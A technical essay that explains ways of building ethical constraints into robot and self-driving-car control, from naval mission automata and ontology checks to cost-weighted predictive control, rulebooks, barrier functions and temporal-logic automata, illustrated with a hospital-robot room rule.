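The group puts ethical constraints at the strategic level because a commander can read and test the orders there and accept responsibility for them. An officer can review a plan with a dozen goals but can't approve every rudder movement in advance. The tactical level has to detect violations because it holds the model of the surroundings. If it reports no violation when a ship is too close, the strategic level has no other information that could reveal the mistake.

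### Three ways for a goal to end

The group calls its mission plans mission execution automata. Each is a finite state machine, a system that is always in one of a fixed list of states and follows fixed rules for moving between them. The states are goals, and the rules have the form

$$\delta: (Q \setminus F) \times \{\mathit{succeed}, \mathit{fail}, \mathit{constraint}\} \to Q.$$

$Q$ is the set of states, and $F$ contains the final states, where the mission ends. For every other goal, $\delta$ gives the next state for each of the three ways the goal can end. "Constraint" means the vehicle has recognised an imminent violation.

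In the group's main example, an underwater vehicle searches area A. If the search succeeds, the vehicle takes a sample there; if not, it searches area B. If it is about to violate a constraint, it skips both areas and goes to meet another vehicle in area C.

Earlier versions had only "succeed" and "fail", so an imminent violation counted as a failure. In this mission, that failure would send the vehicle to search area B. Going there makes sense if the vehicle found nothing in area A, but not if its sonar or safety equipment is faulty, because a second search would be just as risky.

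The "constraint" result is still rather coarse. According to *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2017), it can mean that finishing the goal would be unethical, that time has run out, or that the vehicle can't tell whether it has succeeded. Each goal also has only one constraint branch, so the vehicle does the same thing next whichever constraint is at risk. A mission author who wants different responses has to divide the goal into smaller ones.

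Constraints on the whole mission can also prevent the vehicle from returning to base. The example mission requires working safety equipment from launch to recovery. If the equipment breaks during the search, the vehicle heads for the meeting in area C, but that goal violates the same constraint, and so does the return to base. The mission therefore aborts. This happened in one of the group's test runs, where every goal ended in "constraint".

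*Ethical Control Mission Diagrams* (Brutzman and McGhee, 2019) also gives default rules for branches that a mission's author forgets to draw. A missing constraint branch defaults to the mission's general exception branch or, if the mission has none, to the goal's failure branch. A missing failure branch defaults to the success branch. If the constraint, exception and failure branches are all missing, a vehicle about to violate a constraint therefore carries on as if it had succeeded. The diagrams for lifeboat and pirate missions avoid this with a general exception branch that makes the vehicle halt and await orders.

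Because the plan is finite, people can test it thoroughly. The example has five goals with three possible outcomes each, which gives 15 transitions and, without loops, at most $3^5 = 243$ complete runs. A tester can stand in for the vehicle by typing how each goal ended. With 20 goals there could be up to about 3.5 billion runs, so the plan has to stay small. The group originally banned loops at this level, but now allows them if the author adds time limits. The pirate mission needs loops because the vehicle keeps watching and reporting until the situation changes.

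### One mission file, two translations

Authors write missions in the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language (AVCL), which is based on XML, a text format with labelled fields. Brutzman (2020), in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems using Formal Mission Ontologies for Undersea Warfare*, gives a simplified search goal:

```xml
<Goal area="A" id="goal1">
  <Search nextOnSuccess="goal2" nextOnFailure="goal3"/>
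</Goal>
```

A standard XML checker can find a missing field or a word where a number should be, but it can't check whether the number is right. For example, the group's fuller description of this goal gives a search depth of 25 to 50 metres in the prose and 25 to 75 metres in the XML, and a checker would accept either range.

The group's translators turn the file into Java, Lisp or Prolog for execution. In Prolog, the program that runs missions is 14 lines long and the example mission is 28. Another translator turns the same file into statements in OWL, the language for classes and relations introduced earlier, for checking.

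Since both translations come from one file, nobody has to rewrite the approved orders by hand for the vehicle. But the translators have to be correct. If the Java translator dropped a constraint branch, the OWL version would still pass every check.

### What the check proves

The OWL statements use a vocabulary called the Mission Execution Ontology, which has classes for missions, goals, constraints and vehicles. Its "can execute" property links a vehicle to a goal it can complete, and its "can identify" property links a vehicle to a constraint whose imminent violation it can recognise. If the orders require the vehicle to stay 1,000 metres from ships, a vehicle with no sensor that detects ships is unfit for the mission.

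Brutzman and colleagues claim that the ontology can validate three things: that the vehicles can complete the mission's goals, that no run of the mission breaks a constraint, and that at least some runs might achieve the goals. The argument about constraints has these steps:

1. The vehicle can identify every constraint that applies to its current goal.
2. When a violation is imminent, the vehicle therefore recognises it and ends the goal with "constraint".
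3. The mission moves to another goal before the violation happens.
4. The same holds for every goal, so no run contains a violation.

Step 2 requires the vehicle to recognise every violation, and step 3 requires it to do so early enough to stop. But the ontology records "can identify" only as yes or no. A person enters this value, or the program infers it from a listed feature, such as a sonar that can test for ships. The value doesn't show how often the sonar misses a ship.

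Two rules decide whether a vehicle is fit for a mission. One would rule out any vehicle that can't identify all the mission's constraints, and the other any vehicle that can't accomplish all its goals. Brutzman's 2020 table marks both "Cannot be expressed in DL" (description logic), so the most important part of the check needs another tool besides the ontology.

### Why the group left Prolog, and what it lost

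In the group's early vehicles, a Prolog program ran missions by searching for a proof that all the goals could be satisfied under the given rules. The vehicle acted as the search proceeded. The researchers came to regard this as dangerous because they could not test every case, and a contradiction in the rules could make the vehicle unpredictable.

The group also stopped using Prolog to check missions because checking in Prolog can be undecidable. The description logics behind OWL are decidable, so a correct checker always finishes. Prolog remains useful for running missions, since stepping through a fixed list of goals involves no open-ended search.

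Prolog treats a statement it can't prove as false, and it treats different names as different things. Both conventions suit the checking of orders. OWL follows neither, which causes trouble even with the ontology's simple rule that every mission starts with exactly one goal.

| The author's mistake | What a person would expect | What an OWL reasoner infers |
|---|---|---|
| The mission has no starting goal | An error message | The mission has a starting goal that nobody has named |
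| The mission has two starting goals, "search area A" and "return to base" | An error message | Searching area A and returning to base are the same goal |

The missing goal causes no error because OWL has an open-world reading, in which a fact that isn't listed may still be true. The same reading could hide a missing consent record on the ward. The two goals merge because OWL doesn't assume that different names refer to different things. An author can prevent the merger by declaring all the goals different, and the reasoner will then report a contradiction.

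The open-world reading is more dangerous when it affects a vehicle's abilities. OWL can express the rule that any vehicle able to perform a mission can identify all the mission's constraints. Suppose a planner lists a vehicle as able to perform a mission, but the file has no entry for recognising ships. The reasoner infers that the vehicle can recognise them, rather than reporting an error.

In 2022, Brutzman and colleagues were exploring SHACL, a web standard for checking whether data has a required form. A SHACL rule can require exactly one starting goal, and the checker reports an error if it finds none or two. Queries in SPARQL, a language for searching such data, can find constraints that have no matching "can identify" entry. By September 2020, the group had queries that listed a mission's starting goal and branches, but was still working on queries to test the missions. These tools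 can catch a missing entry, but they can't check whether an entry is true.

### Trials at sea and in simulation

The group began sea experiments in the 1990s with Phoenix, an unmanned submarine about six feet long, and later built a larger one, Aries. Both operated in Monterey Bay. Phoenix completed all its missions in the water, and Aries ran missions written in AVCL, including some with branches for success and failure. Neither vehicle had constraint branches, because the researchers hadn't yet thought of them. The sea trials therefore support the three-level design and the command language, but they are not evidence that a vehicle can recognise and avoid an ethical violation.

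The group has tested constraint branches in simulation. In the basic tests, a person reports how each goal ended and the program chooses the next one. These tests show that the branches lead where the mission's author intended, but they don't test whether the robot can recognize how a goal ended, since the tester supplies that information.

Brutzman's 2020 slides apply the method to four missions: finding a sailor overboard, tracking a lifeboat, defending a merchant ship from pirates, and protecting a hospital ship. In the last mission, enemies secretly attach transmitters to a friendly hospital ship so that it gives off threatening signals. A defensive swarm of robots that reacts only to these signals attacks the ship, which would be a war crime. With constraints, the robots first classify the contact as friend, foe, neutral or unknown, and then ask a person to approve a counterattack. Without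 approval, the defenders search for intruders instead of attacking.

Those slides listed field experiments as future work, and Brutzman and Blais (2021) were still preparing for them in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*. The project's repository page, Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems and Robots*, describes simulation playback of several scenarios. A technical report, *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, recommends that the navy develop a process for qualifying unmanned systems. Such a process could supply the missing evidence if it measured how reliably each vehicle recognises each constraint.

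### Recognition and conflicting duties

Brutzman and colleagues explicitly assume that a robot can interpret its situation well enough to recognise an imminent breach. The robot must also recognise the breach early enough to prevent it. The underwater example requires the vehicle to detect ships within 5,000 metres and stay at least 1,000 metres from them. A ship heading straight for a stationary vehicle at 20 knots covers the 4,000 metres between those two limits in about six and a half minutes. If poor conditions cut the detection range to 1,200 metres, the vehicle has 19 seconds to move before the ship comes within 1,000 metres.

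The mission partly guards against this by also constraining the detection range, so the vehicle has to break off when it can no longer detect ships far enough away. But the vehicle then has to recognise that its sensor has deteriorated, which is hard if a broken sonar and an empty sea produce the same reading.

Recognition is easier in the ocean, the setting the group chose, than in a hospital ward. The 2013 paper notes that charts show most seabed structures and that few civilians are under water. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (2017) adds that telling friend from foe is much simpler on the ocean than on land.

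Brutzman and colleagues also assume that the mission plan has already settled any conflict between duties. This makes the vehicle predictable and gives investigators a person to question, but it only works for conflicts that the plan's author foresaw. Suppose a vehicle is ordered to stay out of a shipping lane and detects someone drowning there. Unless the author planned for this, the vehicle stays out, because it cannot weigh a life against the constraint.

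The orders can require the vehicle to ask a person. In the pirate mission, a human must authorise lethal force, and the vehicle checks during the attack that the authorisation still holds. However, the group designed its method for vehicles that may lose contact with their commanders, so whoever writes the orders must also decide what happens when nobody answers.

### The room rule as a mission

The main constraint on the hospital robot, W, might be that it may be in a room only if, when it entered, it had consent or there was an emergency. Another constraint forbids touching people.

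| Goal | Succeed | Fail | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ask for consent at the door | Go to 2 | Go to 4 | Go to 3 |
| 2. Enter and deliver the tray | Go to 4 | Go to 3 | Go to 3 |
| 3. Leave the room within 30 seconds | Go to 4 | Go to 5 | Go to 5 |
| 4. Return to the nurses' station | End | Go to 6 | Go to 3 |
| 5. Call a nurse and keep trying to leave | Go to 4 | Go to 6 | Go to 6 |
| 6. Stop and wait for staff | Final state | | |

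Unlike the governor, this plan gives the robot something to do after a wrongful entry. If the robot discovers during goal 2 that it went in without consent, it switches to goal 3 and leaves. If it misses the deadline, it calls a nurse and keeps trying. The mission log records that goal 2 ended with "constraint", but not which constraint was responsible. A nurse could check the plan by reading in the table what happens after each result. The branch from goal 4 back to goal 3 creates a loop, so the mission also needs an overall time limit.

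The author has to apply W to goals 1, 2 and 4 but not to goals 3 and 5, which carry the duty to leave. If W covered the whole mission, a robot in the wrong room would already be violating it when it tried to leave. Goals 3 and 5 would each end immediately, and the robot would stop in the patient's room and wait for staff.

The tactical level must enforce the deadline because the strategic level has no clock. If the timer starts with goal 3 and the robot takes ten seconds to detect its mistake, it can spend 40 seconds in the room without missing the programmed deadline. The timer should therefore start when the robot enters the room.

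The emergency clause fits inside W as an exception, but the plan has no branch for an alarm that sounds while the robot waits at the door. The author could count an alarm as success at goal 1, but the robot would then enter with a lunch tray during a cardiac arrest. To make the robot do something useful, such as clearing the doorway for the resuscitation team, the author would have to write a separate emergency mission and add a program that interrupts the delivery to start it.

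## Driving rules as costs and constraints in a control law

A naval mission plan selects the next goal from a short list. A self-driving car also has to choose a steering angle and a braking force from a continuous range many times a second. At that level, a rule has to be part of the calculation that produces the next command, because it can't be a branch in a plan.

Thornton, Pan and colleagues (2017), in *Incorporating Ethical Considerations Into Automated Vehicle Control*, built ethical considerations into model predictive control, a common method in automated driving. The controller predicts where the car will go over the next few seconds under different commands and finds the sequence of commands with the lowest total cost. It carries out the first command, takes new measurements and solves the problem again. According to Németh's (2023) summary in *Coordinated Control Design for Ethical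 Maneuvering of Autonomous Vehicles*, they expressed ethical rules as constraints, which limit what the controller may choose, and included utilitarian principles in the cost it minimises.

### The optimisation problem

Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, explain the idea with a car that follows a lane. In simplified notation, the controller solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; C_1\sum_{i=1}^{N} e(i)^2 + C_2\sum_{j=1}^{N-1}\big|\delta(j+1)-\delta(j)\big|$$

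$$\text{subject to}\quad x(i+1)=f\big(x(i),\delta(i)\big),\quad |\delta(i)|\le\delta_{\max},\quad y(i)\le y_{\text{line}},\quad x(i)\notin \mathcal{B}.$$

- $N$ is the number of time steps that the controller looks ahead.
- $\delta(i)$ is the steering angle at step $i$, and $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest angle the steering can reach.
- $e(i)$ is the distance between the car's predicted position and the middle of its lane.
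- $C_1$ and $C_2$ are weights. A larger $C_2$ gives gentler steering and a looser fit to the lane.
- $x(i)$ is the state of the car, and $f$ is a model of how it responds to steering.
- $y(i)$ is the sideways position of the car's left edge, and $y_{\text{line}}$ is the position of the centre line.
- $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of states in which the car touches a person, a vehicle or another object.

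Minimising a cost corresponds to consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, while imposing a constraint corresponds to deontology, which rules out some actions whatever their results. In the formula, no improvement in smoothness can justify hitting a pedestrian, because a constraint forbids any path through one. The mechanical limit on the steering is the same kind of constraint mathematically.

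An engineer still has to decide which parts of the doctrine belong in the cost. Gerdes and Thornton argue against a single cost for all the harm the car might do. Such a cost would need far more information than the sensors supply, and it could have perverse effects. In an example they take from Noah Goodall, a car that minimises injuries steers into a motorcyclist wearing a helmet to avoid one who isn't, which penalises people for wearing helmets.

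Gerdes and Thornton propose rules about collisions, which require the car only to classify objects, not to predict injuries. The car should not hit a pedestrian or cyclist. It should not hit another vehicle unless this is the only way to keep the first rule, and it should not hit any other object unless this is the only way to keep the first two. The drawback is that the car would destroy any amount of property to spare a pedestrian a bruise. Gerdes and Thornton think society might accept this in return for clear priorities.

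Gerdes and Thornton suggest constraints for avoiding collisions and costs for traffic laws, because human drivers don't treat those laws as absolute. People roll through stop signs and cross a double yellow line to get around a double-parked car.

### The blocked lane

In their simulations, the car's behaviour depends heavily on that choice. A car on a two-lane road with a shoulder meets an obstacle that blocks its lane. If both lane boundaries are hard constraints, the car stops behind the obstacle and adds to the obstruction for other traffic. If crossing the centre line has a low cost, as it might in a passing zone, the car overtakes on the left when no traffic is coming. Where poor visibility makes the other lane too dangerous, the designer can keep that cost high and let the car use the shoulder.

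The Stanford group also tested this on real vehicles. In *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, Thornton (2018) reports experiments with a predictive steering controller on an obstructed two-lane road with a double yellow line. New Atlas' *Should autonomous vehicles be programmed to break the law?* describes three behaviours the group demonstrated: the car stops, passes as close to the obstacle as it can to cross the line as little as possible, or swings wide into the other lane. Thornton said the close pass could be very uncomfortable for the passenger.

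A reporter saw something similar in a test that used cones and sawhorses to represent a road crew. The car veered at the last moment and nearly hit the cones, according to HeraldNet's *What are the ‘ethics’ of self-driving cars?*. The article doesn't give the cause, but a cost that grows with every centimetre across the line can easily produce this behaviour. Such a cost pulls the car back towards the crew, whereas most drivers who had decided to cross the line would give the crew plenty of space.

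Gerdes later took a stricter view of traffic law. Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* holds that an automated vehicle has good reason to break the law only when it must do so to avoid a collision. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022), co-written by Gerdes, likewise starts from traffic law and the duty of care towards other road users instead of weighing outcomes. Under the collision rule, a car may cross the line to avoid a cyclist if the other lane is clear. It may not cross to pass a parked van if it can safely stop behind it, which brings back the problem of the stranded car.

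### Slack variables and finite weights

Sometimes no command satisfies every constraint. The controller still has to send something to the wheels, so engineers often add a slack variable, a number that measures how far the car breaks a constraint. For the centre line, the constraint and the extra cost are

$$y(i)\le y_{\text{line}}+s(i),\qquad s(i)\ge 0,\qquad \text{added cost } W\sum_{i=1}^{N}s(i).$$

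If $s(i)$ is 0.4, the car is 40 centimetres over the line at step $i$. Engineers call a constraint that can be broken for a penalty a soft constraint. A larger weight $W$ increases the penalty for crossing the line, and a designer can rank several constraints by giving them different weights.

Gerdes and Thornton describe a soft constraint as one that normally holds but can be violated at a high cost when the problem otherwise has no solution. In their blocked-lane example, however, a solution exists because the car can stop without breaking any rule. The car still crosses the soft boundary to pass, because passing has a lower cost than stopping.

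A numerical case makes the difference from a prohibition clear. Németh's cost includes a term for progress, $(v_{\max}-v)^2$ at each step, where $v$ is the car's speed and $v_{\max}$ the speed limit. Suppose a designer adds this term, with a weight of 1, to a controller that looks 5 seconds ahead in 50 steps. To pass a parked van, the car must spend 20 steps one metre over the line. With $W=500$, the violation costs $500\times 20\times 1=10{,}000$, and the steering adds another 500. If we ignore the time spent changing speed, the comparison is:

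| Speed limit | Cost of standing still | Cost of crossing the line | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | $50\times 10^2=5{,}000$ | 10,500 | Wait |
| 15 m/s | $50\times 15^2=11{,}250$ | 10,500 | Cross |

On the faster road, the cost of lost progress exceeds the penalty for crossing the double yellow line, so the car crosses. The designer never decided that the line matters less there, where oncoming traffic is also more dangerous. On the slower road, the car waits behind the van indefinitely because it plans only 5 seconds ahead at each step. If a faster computer lets an engineer extend the horizon to 11 seconds, the cost of standing still rises to 11,000 and the car crosses.

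A much larger $W$ would prevent this particular trade, but Gerdes and Thornton warn that when some costs are orders of magnitude larger than others, the problem can become numerically unstable and produce abrupt or extreme commands. The form of the penalty also matters. Suppose that without a penalty the controller would drive one metre over the line, and that straying from that path costs the square of the distance. If the penalty for being $s$ metres over the line is $99s^2$, the controller minimises $(1-s)^2+99s^2$ and drives one centimetre over. A larger weight shrinks the violation but never removes it. If the penalty is $Ws$ instead, any weight of 2 or more keeps the car from crossing the line. But if the controller would otherwise drive three metres over, the weight has to be at least 6. A finite weight can therefore work like a prohibition, but only while the benefit of breaking the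 rule stays below the level the designer allowed for.

Németh avoids the trade-off by keeping the ethical constraints hard. His car must stay on the road even when the pavement looks empty, because the car's measurements might be wrong. He draws the principle from Protestant ethics, in which it would be hubris for a machine to break rules that humans must keep. If the controller finds no legal path, the car brakes as hard as it can and holds its course. It may still collide with something, but other people can predict what it will do and get out of its way.

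Németh's constraints treat every obstacle alike, so the car never compares one person with another, but nothing makes it hit a cardboard box instead of a child. The car may pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and including that choice in the constraints can require a slower kind of solver. Németh therefore has a planner choose the path first and the predictive controller follow it. He assumes error-free measurements in both parts, even though he keeps the car off the pavement because errors are possible.

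Even a hard constraint holds only while the controller is driving. Every autonomous vehicle Gerdes and Thornton knew of had an emergency switch that returned control to the driver. They asked whether a car that predicts a crash should hand control to someone who may have been reading a moment earlier.

### Rulebooks

Designers can also rank violations without converting them to a common scale. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a method that they used on self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy. Each rule is a function $r$ that takes a possible outcome, such as a complete trajectory, and returns a number for how badly the outcome violates the rule, with zero meaning no violation. Signal temporal logic, a language for describing changing quantities, can supply this number for rules about time.

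A rulebook is a set of these rules with an order of priority. The order may be partial, so two rules can have no ranking between them. Trajectory $a$ is at least as good as trajectory $b$ if

$$\text{for every rule } r \text{ with } r(a)>r(b),\ \text{there is a higher-priority rule } r' \text{ with } r'(a)<r'(b).$$

In words, $a$ may do worse on a rule only if it does better on a more important one. The planner picks a trajectory that no other available trajectory beats.

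Suppose a car is about to overtake a cyclist on a narrow road. Its rules, from most to least important, are to avoid collisions, leave the cyclist 1.5 metres of space, and stay on its own side of the centre line.

| Rule, and how it measures a violation | Trajectory A: squeeze past within the lane | Trajectory B: cross the line |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No collision (speed of impact) | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Space for the cyclist (metres missing) | 0.7 | 0 |
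| 3. Stay in the lane (metres over the line) | 0 | 0.8 |

The trajectories tie on rule 1, and B does better on rule 2, so B wins even though it does worse on the lower-ranked rule 3. It would still win if it went two metres over the line. If the rules were instead weighted at 10 per metre for rule 2 and 5 per metre for rule 3, A would cost 7 and B would cost 4, so the car would still choose B. But if B went two metres over the line, it would cost 10, and the car would choose A and squeeze past the cyclist.

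If the rule writers leave rules 2 and 3 unranked, neither trajectory is at least as good as the other. The planner can then follow either, or the rule writers can add a rule to decide. The missing ranking is visible here, whereas a weighted sum always produces an answer, even if nobody considered which rule matters more.

Strict priority produces odd results of its own. If A left the cyclist 1.49 metres, one centimetre too little, the car would still go two metres over the line instead, even though the error in its position estimate may be larger than that centimetre. The problem is worse if rule 1 measures the *probability* of a collision. Two trajectories almost never have exactly the same probability, so rule 1 alone would settle nearly every choice. A designer can count violations below some tolerance as zero, but the tolerance is another number that someone has to choose.

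Driving rules also vary between places. Censi and colleagues worked out which changes to a rulebook preserve its existing constraints, so a company can add local rules without reconsidering how all the rules are ranked.

### Control barrier functions

A rulebook compares whole trajectories, whereas a control barrier function works at a lower level of control and corrects one command at a time. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) presents the theory and applications, including car safety systems and a robot walking on stepping stones.

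The designer writes a function $h(x)$ that is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. The command $u$ must then satisfy

$$\dot h(x,u)\ge-\alpha h(x),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, $h$ may fall quickly. The closer the robot gets, the more slowly $h$ may fall, and at the boundary it may not fall at all. A robot that starts in a safe state and always meets this condition stays safe.

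When another program proposes a command $u_{\text{prop}}$, the filter makes the smallest correction that satisfies the condition:

$$u^*=\arg\min_u\,\|u-u_{\text{prop}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,u)\ge-\alpha h(x).$$

Take the hospital robot as it approaches a patient's door without consent. It must stop half a metre short of the threshold, so $h=d-0.5$, where $d$ is its distance from the threshold in metres. If the command is its speed $v$ towards the door, then $\dot h=-v$ and the condition becomes $v\le\alpha(d-0.5)$. With $\alpha=0.5$ per second and a proposed speed of 1 m/s, the filter does the following:

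| Distance to the threshold | $h$ | Highest permitted speed | Command after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 m | 4 m | 2 m/s | 1 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.7 m | 0.2 m | 0.1 m/s | 0.1 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A car can't change its speed instantly, so its function must include the distance it needs to brake. If it can brake at 5 m/s², a suitable choice is $h=d-v^2/10$. At 15 m/s and 40 metres from a stationary obstacle, $h$ is 17.5 metres. With $\alpha=1$, the condition limits acceleration to about 0.8 m/s². At the same speed and 30 metres away, the car must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, and at 22.5 metres, where $h$ is zero, it must brake at the full 5 m/s². The guarantee holds only if the car can brake as hard as the function assumes. On an icy road where it can brake at only 2 m/s², it needs about 56 metres to stop, so it can't avoid an obstacle 40 metres ahead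 by braking.

The filter accounts only for the present instant. It keeps the car from hitting the van but does not find a way round it, so it works best below a planner with a longer time horizon.

### Planners that distribute risk

The examples so far have assumed that the car knows where everyone is going. In real traffic it doesn't, so it has to work with risk, usually the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp built a planner that aims to distribute risk fairly among all road users, described in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022). They presented it as the first ethical trajectory planner that both followed the 20 recommendations of a European Commission expert group and applied to traffic situations in general.

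"Fair" still needs a formula, because two planners that could both be called fair may choose different trajectories. Suppose one trajectory gives a cyclist 8 units of risk and the car's passengers 1, while another gives each side 5. A planner that minimises total risk will choose the first, since its total is 9 rather than 10. One that protects whoever is worst off will choose the second, which also distributes the risk equally.

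*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) observes that planners commonly define risk as potential harm to the automated vehicle. In the example, such a planner would choose the trajectory that leaves the cyclist with 8 units. The paper proposes a planner that can switch between the perspectives of all road users when minimising risk. It also acknowledges that ethical driving is hard to define objectively, and therefore hard to measure and control.

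*A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) scores trajectories by the reasons that different people would have for or against them. Its example is a car that could overtake a cyclist by crossing double yellow lines. Policymakers, vulnerable road users and passengers each have reasons for or against this. Separate scores let a reviewer see who has grounds to object to a trajectory, but the planner must still combine or rank the scores before it can choose a trajectory.

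### The room rule in a control law

Rules about distance translate well into a control law. The barrier at the door enforces the ban on entering and also requires a robot already inside to leave. If the robot is two metres inside the room, $d$ is $-2$ and $h$ is $-2.5$, so the condition $v\le\alpha h$ requires it to move outwards at 1.25 m/s or more. But that is a brisk walking pace, which may be unsafe beside a bed, and a slow robot can't reach it.

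The deadline can also become geometry. If the robot's top speed is 0.2 m/s, it can still get out in time as long as

$$h=0.2\,(30-t)-p\ge 0,$$

where $t$ is the number of seconds since it entered and $p$ is its distance inside the room. Ten seconds after entering, a robot three metres inside has one metre to spare. If it is still there at 15 seconds, $h$ is zero and it must leave at full speed. Taken alone, this condition would let the robot loiter until the last possible moment, which follows the letter of the rule. A cost on each second in the room would make it leave sooner.

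Consent doesn't translate in this way, because no steering command changes it and it has no rate of change to control. As with Nav2's painted map, another program has to switch the barrier on and off. If the patient withdraws her consent while the robot is at her bedside, the barrier switches on with $h$ already negative, and the robot may need a planned route out instead of a sudden correction.

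If the optimisation treats consent only as a penalty term, the robot could still enter after a clear refusal when a delivery is late enough. For example, an engineer might set the penalty for entry at $(1-p_c)W$, where $p_c$ is the estimated probability that the patient has agreed. A 90% estimate would then give a tenth of the penalty for a clear refusal. The penalty for a clear refusal would be $W$, which is finite, so the penalty for a late delivery could exceed it.

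### Who chooses the weights

Critics of cost functions object that the weights hide value judgements. Gerdes and Thornton partly agree, saying that the trade-offs in a cost can obscure how important a goal really is. They also give the main reply, which is that programmers, regulators and road users can discuss priorities openly once ethical aims are written as costs and constraints. A human driver's priorities, such as how much she values obeying a double yellow line against saving five seconds, can't be inspected in this way.

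The reply is right about access, but a list of weights is not much use to the public. Someone who read that $W$ was 500 could not have guessed that the car would wait on one road and cross the line on another, or that a longer horizon would change its behaviour. A regulator would learn more from a table of the situations in which the car breaks each rule. Logging the slack variables after deployment could also help, because their values would show how far and for how long the car had crossed the line.

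Designers can choose the weights in more principled ways than tuning them until the ride feels right. Thornton uses virtue ethics to motivate the weights on path tracking, obstacle avoidance and traffic law, considering what a person of good character would do in a given role. Similarly, Gerdes and Thornton suggest that an automated taxi might put more weight on its passengers' comfort, and an ambulance might keep a wider margin from pedestrians. For a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, Thornton used value sensitive design, a method that links human values to engineering requirements and revises the design in rounds. After two rounds, she had speed controllers that used the car's estimate of whether a pedestrian would cross, and she tested them on a closed course.

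Another option is to let the passenger choose how much distance the car keeps from others. Pickering, Kim and colleagues (2025) simulated this for motorway driving in *Variable trust control setting for autonomous vehicle highway navigation*. The user sets the size of a virtual boundary between automated vehicles, and a predictive controller uses that boundary to guide its driving. The setting is meant to help people feel in control, but a smaller gap also affects the people in the other car, who have no say in it.

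## Temporal-logic rules compiled into automata

A predictive controller compares paths over the next few seconds, but many ethical rules depend on the order of events over minutes or hours. A robot may have to ask before it enters, or clean its gripper between two patients. To follow such a rule, it has to remember what has already happened. Linear temporal logic, or LTL, can express these rules, and a program can translate an LTL formula into an automaton, a finite state machine that reads which atoms are true at each step and stores the history relevant to the rule in its current state.

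In 1977, Amir Pnueli proposed LTL for reasoning about computer programs. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) used it to constrain a robot whose plans came from a language model. The "safety chip" is software that engineers can add to an existing robot without changing its planner.

### Next, eventually, always and until

An LTL formula describes a run, which is a sequence of steps with a set of true atoms at each step. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, define the operators as follows, where $\varphi$ and $\psi$ stand for any formulas:

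| Operator | Name | When the formula is true |
|---|---|---|
| $X\varphi$ | Next | $\varphi$ holds at the next step |
| $F\varphi$ | Eventually | $\varphi$ holds now or at some later step |
| $G\varphi$ | Always | $\varphi$ holds now and at every later step |
| $\varphi\,U\,\psi$ | Until | $\psi$ holds now or at some later step, and $\varphi$ holds at every step before that |

The order of the symbols matters. $G\neg\mathit{epoxy}$ means that the robot is never on the epoxy floor, while $\neg G\,\mathit{epoxy}$ means only that it isn't always there. Tumova and colleagues want their example robot to avoid the epoxy floor, but their formula contains $\neg G\,\mathit{epoxy}$, which a robot could satisfy by stepping off the epoxy once.

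The meaning of "next" depends on how an engineer divides time into steps. A new step might begin whenever an atom changes, whenever the robot enters a new cell of its map, or every tenth of a second. $X\,\mathit{leave}$ could therefore give the robot a tenth of a second or an hour to leave.

"Until" also has a weak form, $\varphi\,W\,\psi$, which is true even if $\psi$ never happens, as long as $\varphi$ always holds. "Don't enter before the patient answers" should normally use the weak form, because with the strong form the robot breaks the rule if the patient never answers.

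### An automaton for the room rule

Let $r$ mean that the robot is in the room, $c$ that it has consent and $m$ that there is an emergency. If each step lasts ten seconds, the room rule becomes two formulas:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Ban:}\quad & G\big((\neg r\land\neg c\land\neg m)\to X\neg r\big)\\
\text{Repair:}\quad & G\big((\neg r\land\neg c\land\neg m\land Xr)\to X(X\neg r\lor XX\neg r\lor XXX\neg r)\big)
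\end{aligned}$$

If a robot is outside and there is neither consent nor an emergency, the ban requires it to still be outside at the next step. The repair formula requires a robot that has entered wrongly to be out within three steps.

An engineer might join the formulas with "and", as Yang and colleagues do with their constraints. But the joined formula means the same as the ban alone, because a run that obeys the ban never contains a wrongful entry. This is the redundancy from Chisholm's paradox in temporal form. If someone pushes the robot into the room, the joined formula becomes false and nothing the robot does can make it true again. A monitor that accepts only actions compatible with the formula would then reject every action, including leaving the room.

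The engineer can avoid it by building an automaton that logs a wrongful entry and then moves to a state for repairing it:

- **Outside:** The robot is in the corridor. If it crosses the threshold after a step with consent or an emergency, the automaton moves to Admitted. Otherwise it logs a violation and moves to Thirty.
- **Admitted:** The robot entered properly. The automaton returns to Outside when it leaves.
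- **Thirty, Twenty and Ten:** The robot entered wrongly and has that many seconds left. The automaton counts down at each step and returns to Outside if the robot leaves.
- **Late:** The deadline has passed. The automaton logs another violation and stays here until the robot leaves.

The planner can choose to enter, wait or leave. A filter removes "enter" in the Outside state when there is neither consent nor an emergency, and it removes "wait" in Ten and Late. Here is a short run:

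| Time | What has happened | State | Action removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The robot reaches the door | Outside | Enter |
| 10 s | The patient says yes | Outside | None |
| 20 s | The robot has entered | Admitted | None |
| 30 s | The patient asks it to go | Admitted | None |
| 40 s | The robot has left | Outside | Enter |
| 50 s | A visitor has pushed it back in | Thirty | None |
| 60 s | The visitor is blocking the doorway | Twenty | None |
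| 70 s | The doorway is clear | Ten | Wait |
| 80 s | The robot has left | Outside | Enter |
| 90 s | An alarm sounds in the room | Outside | None |

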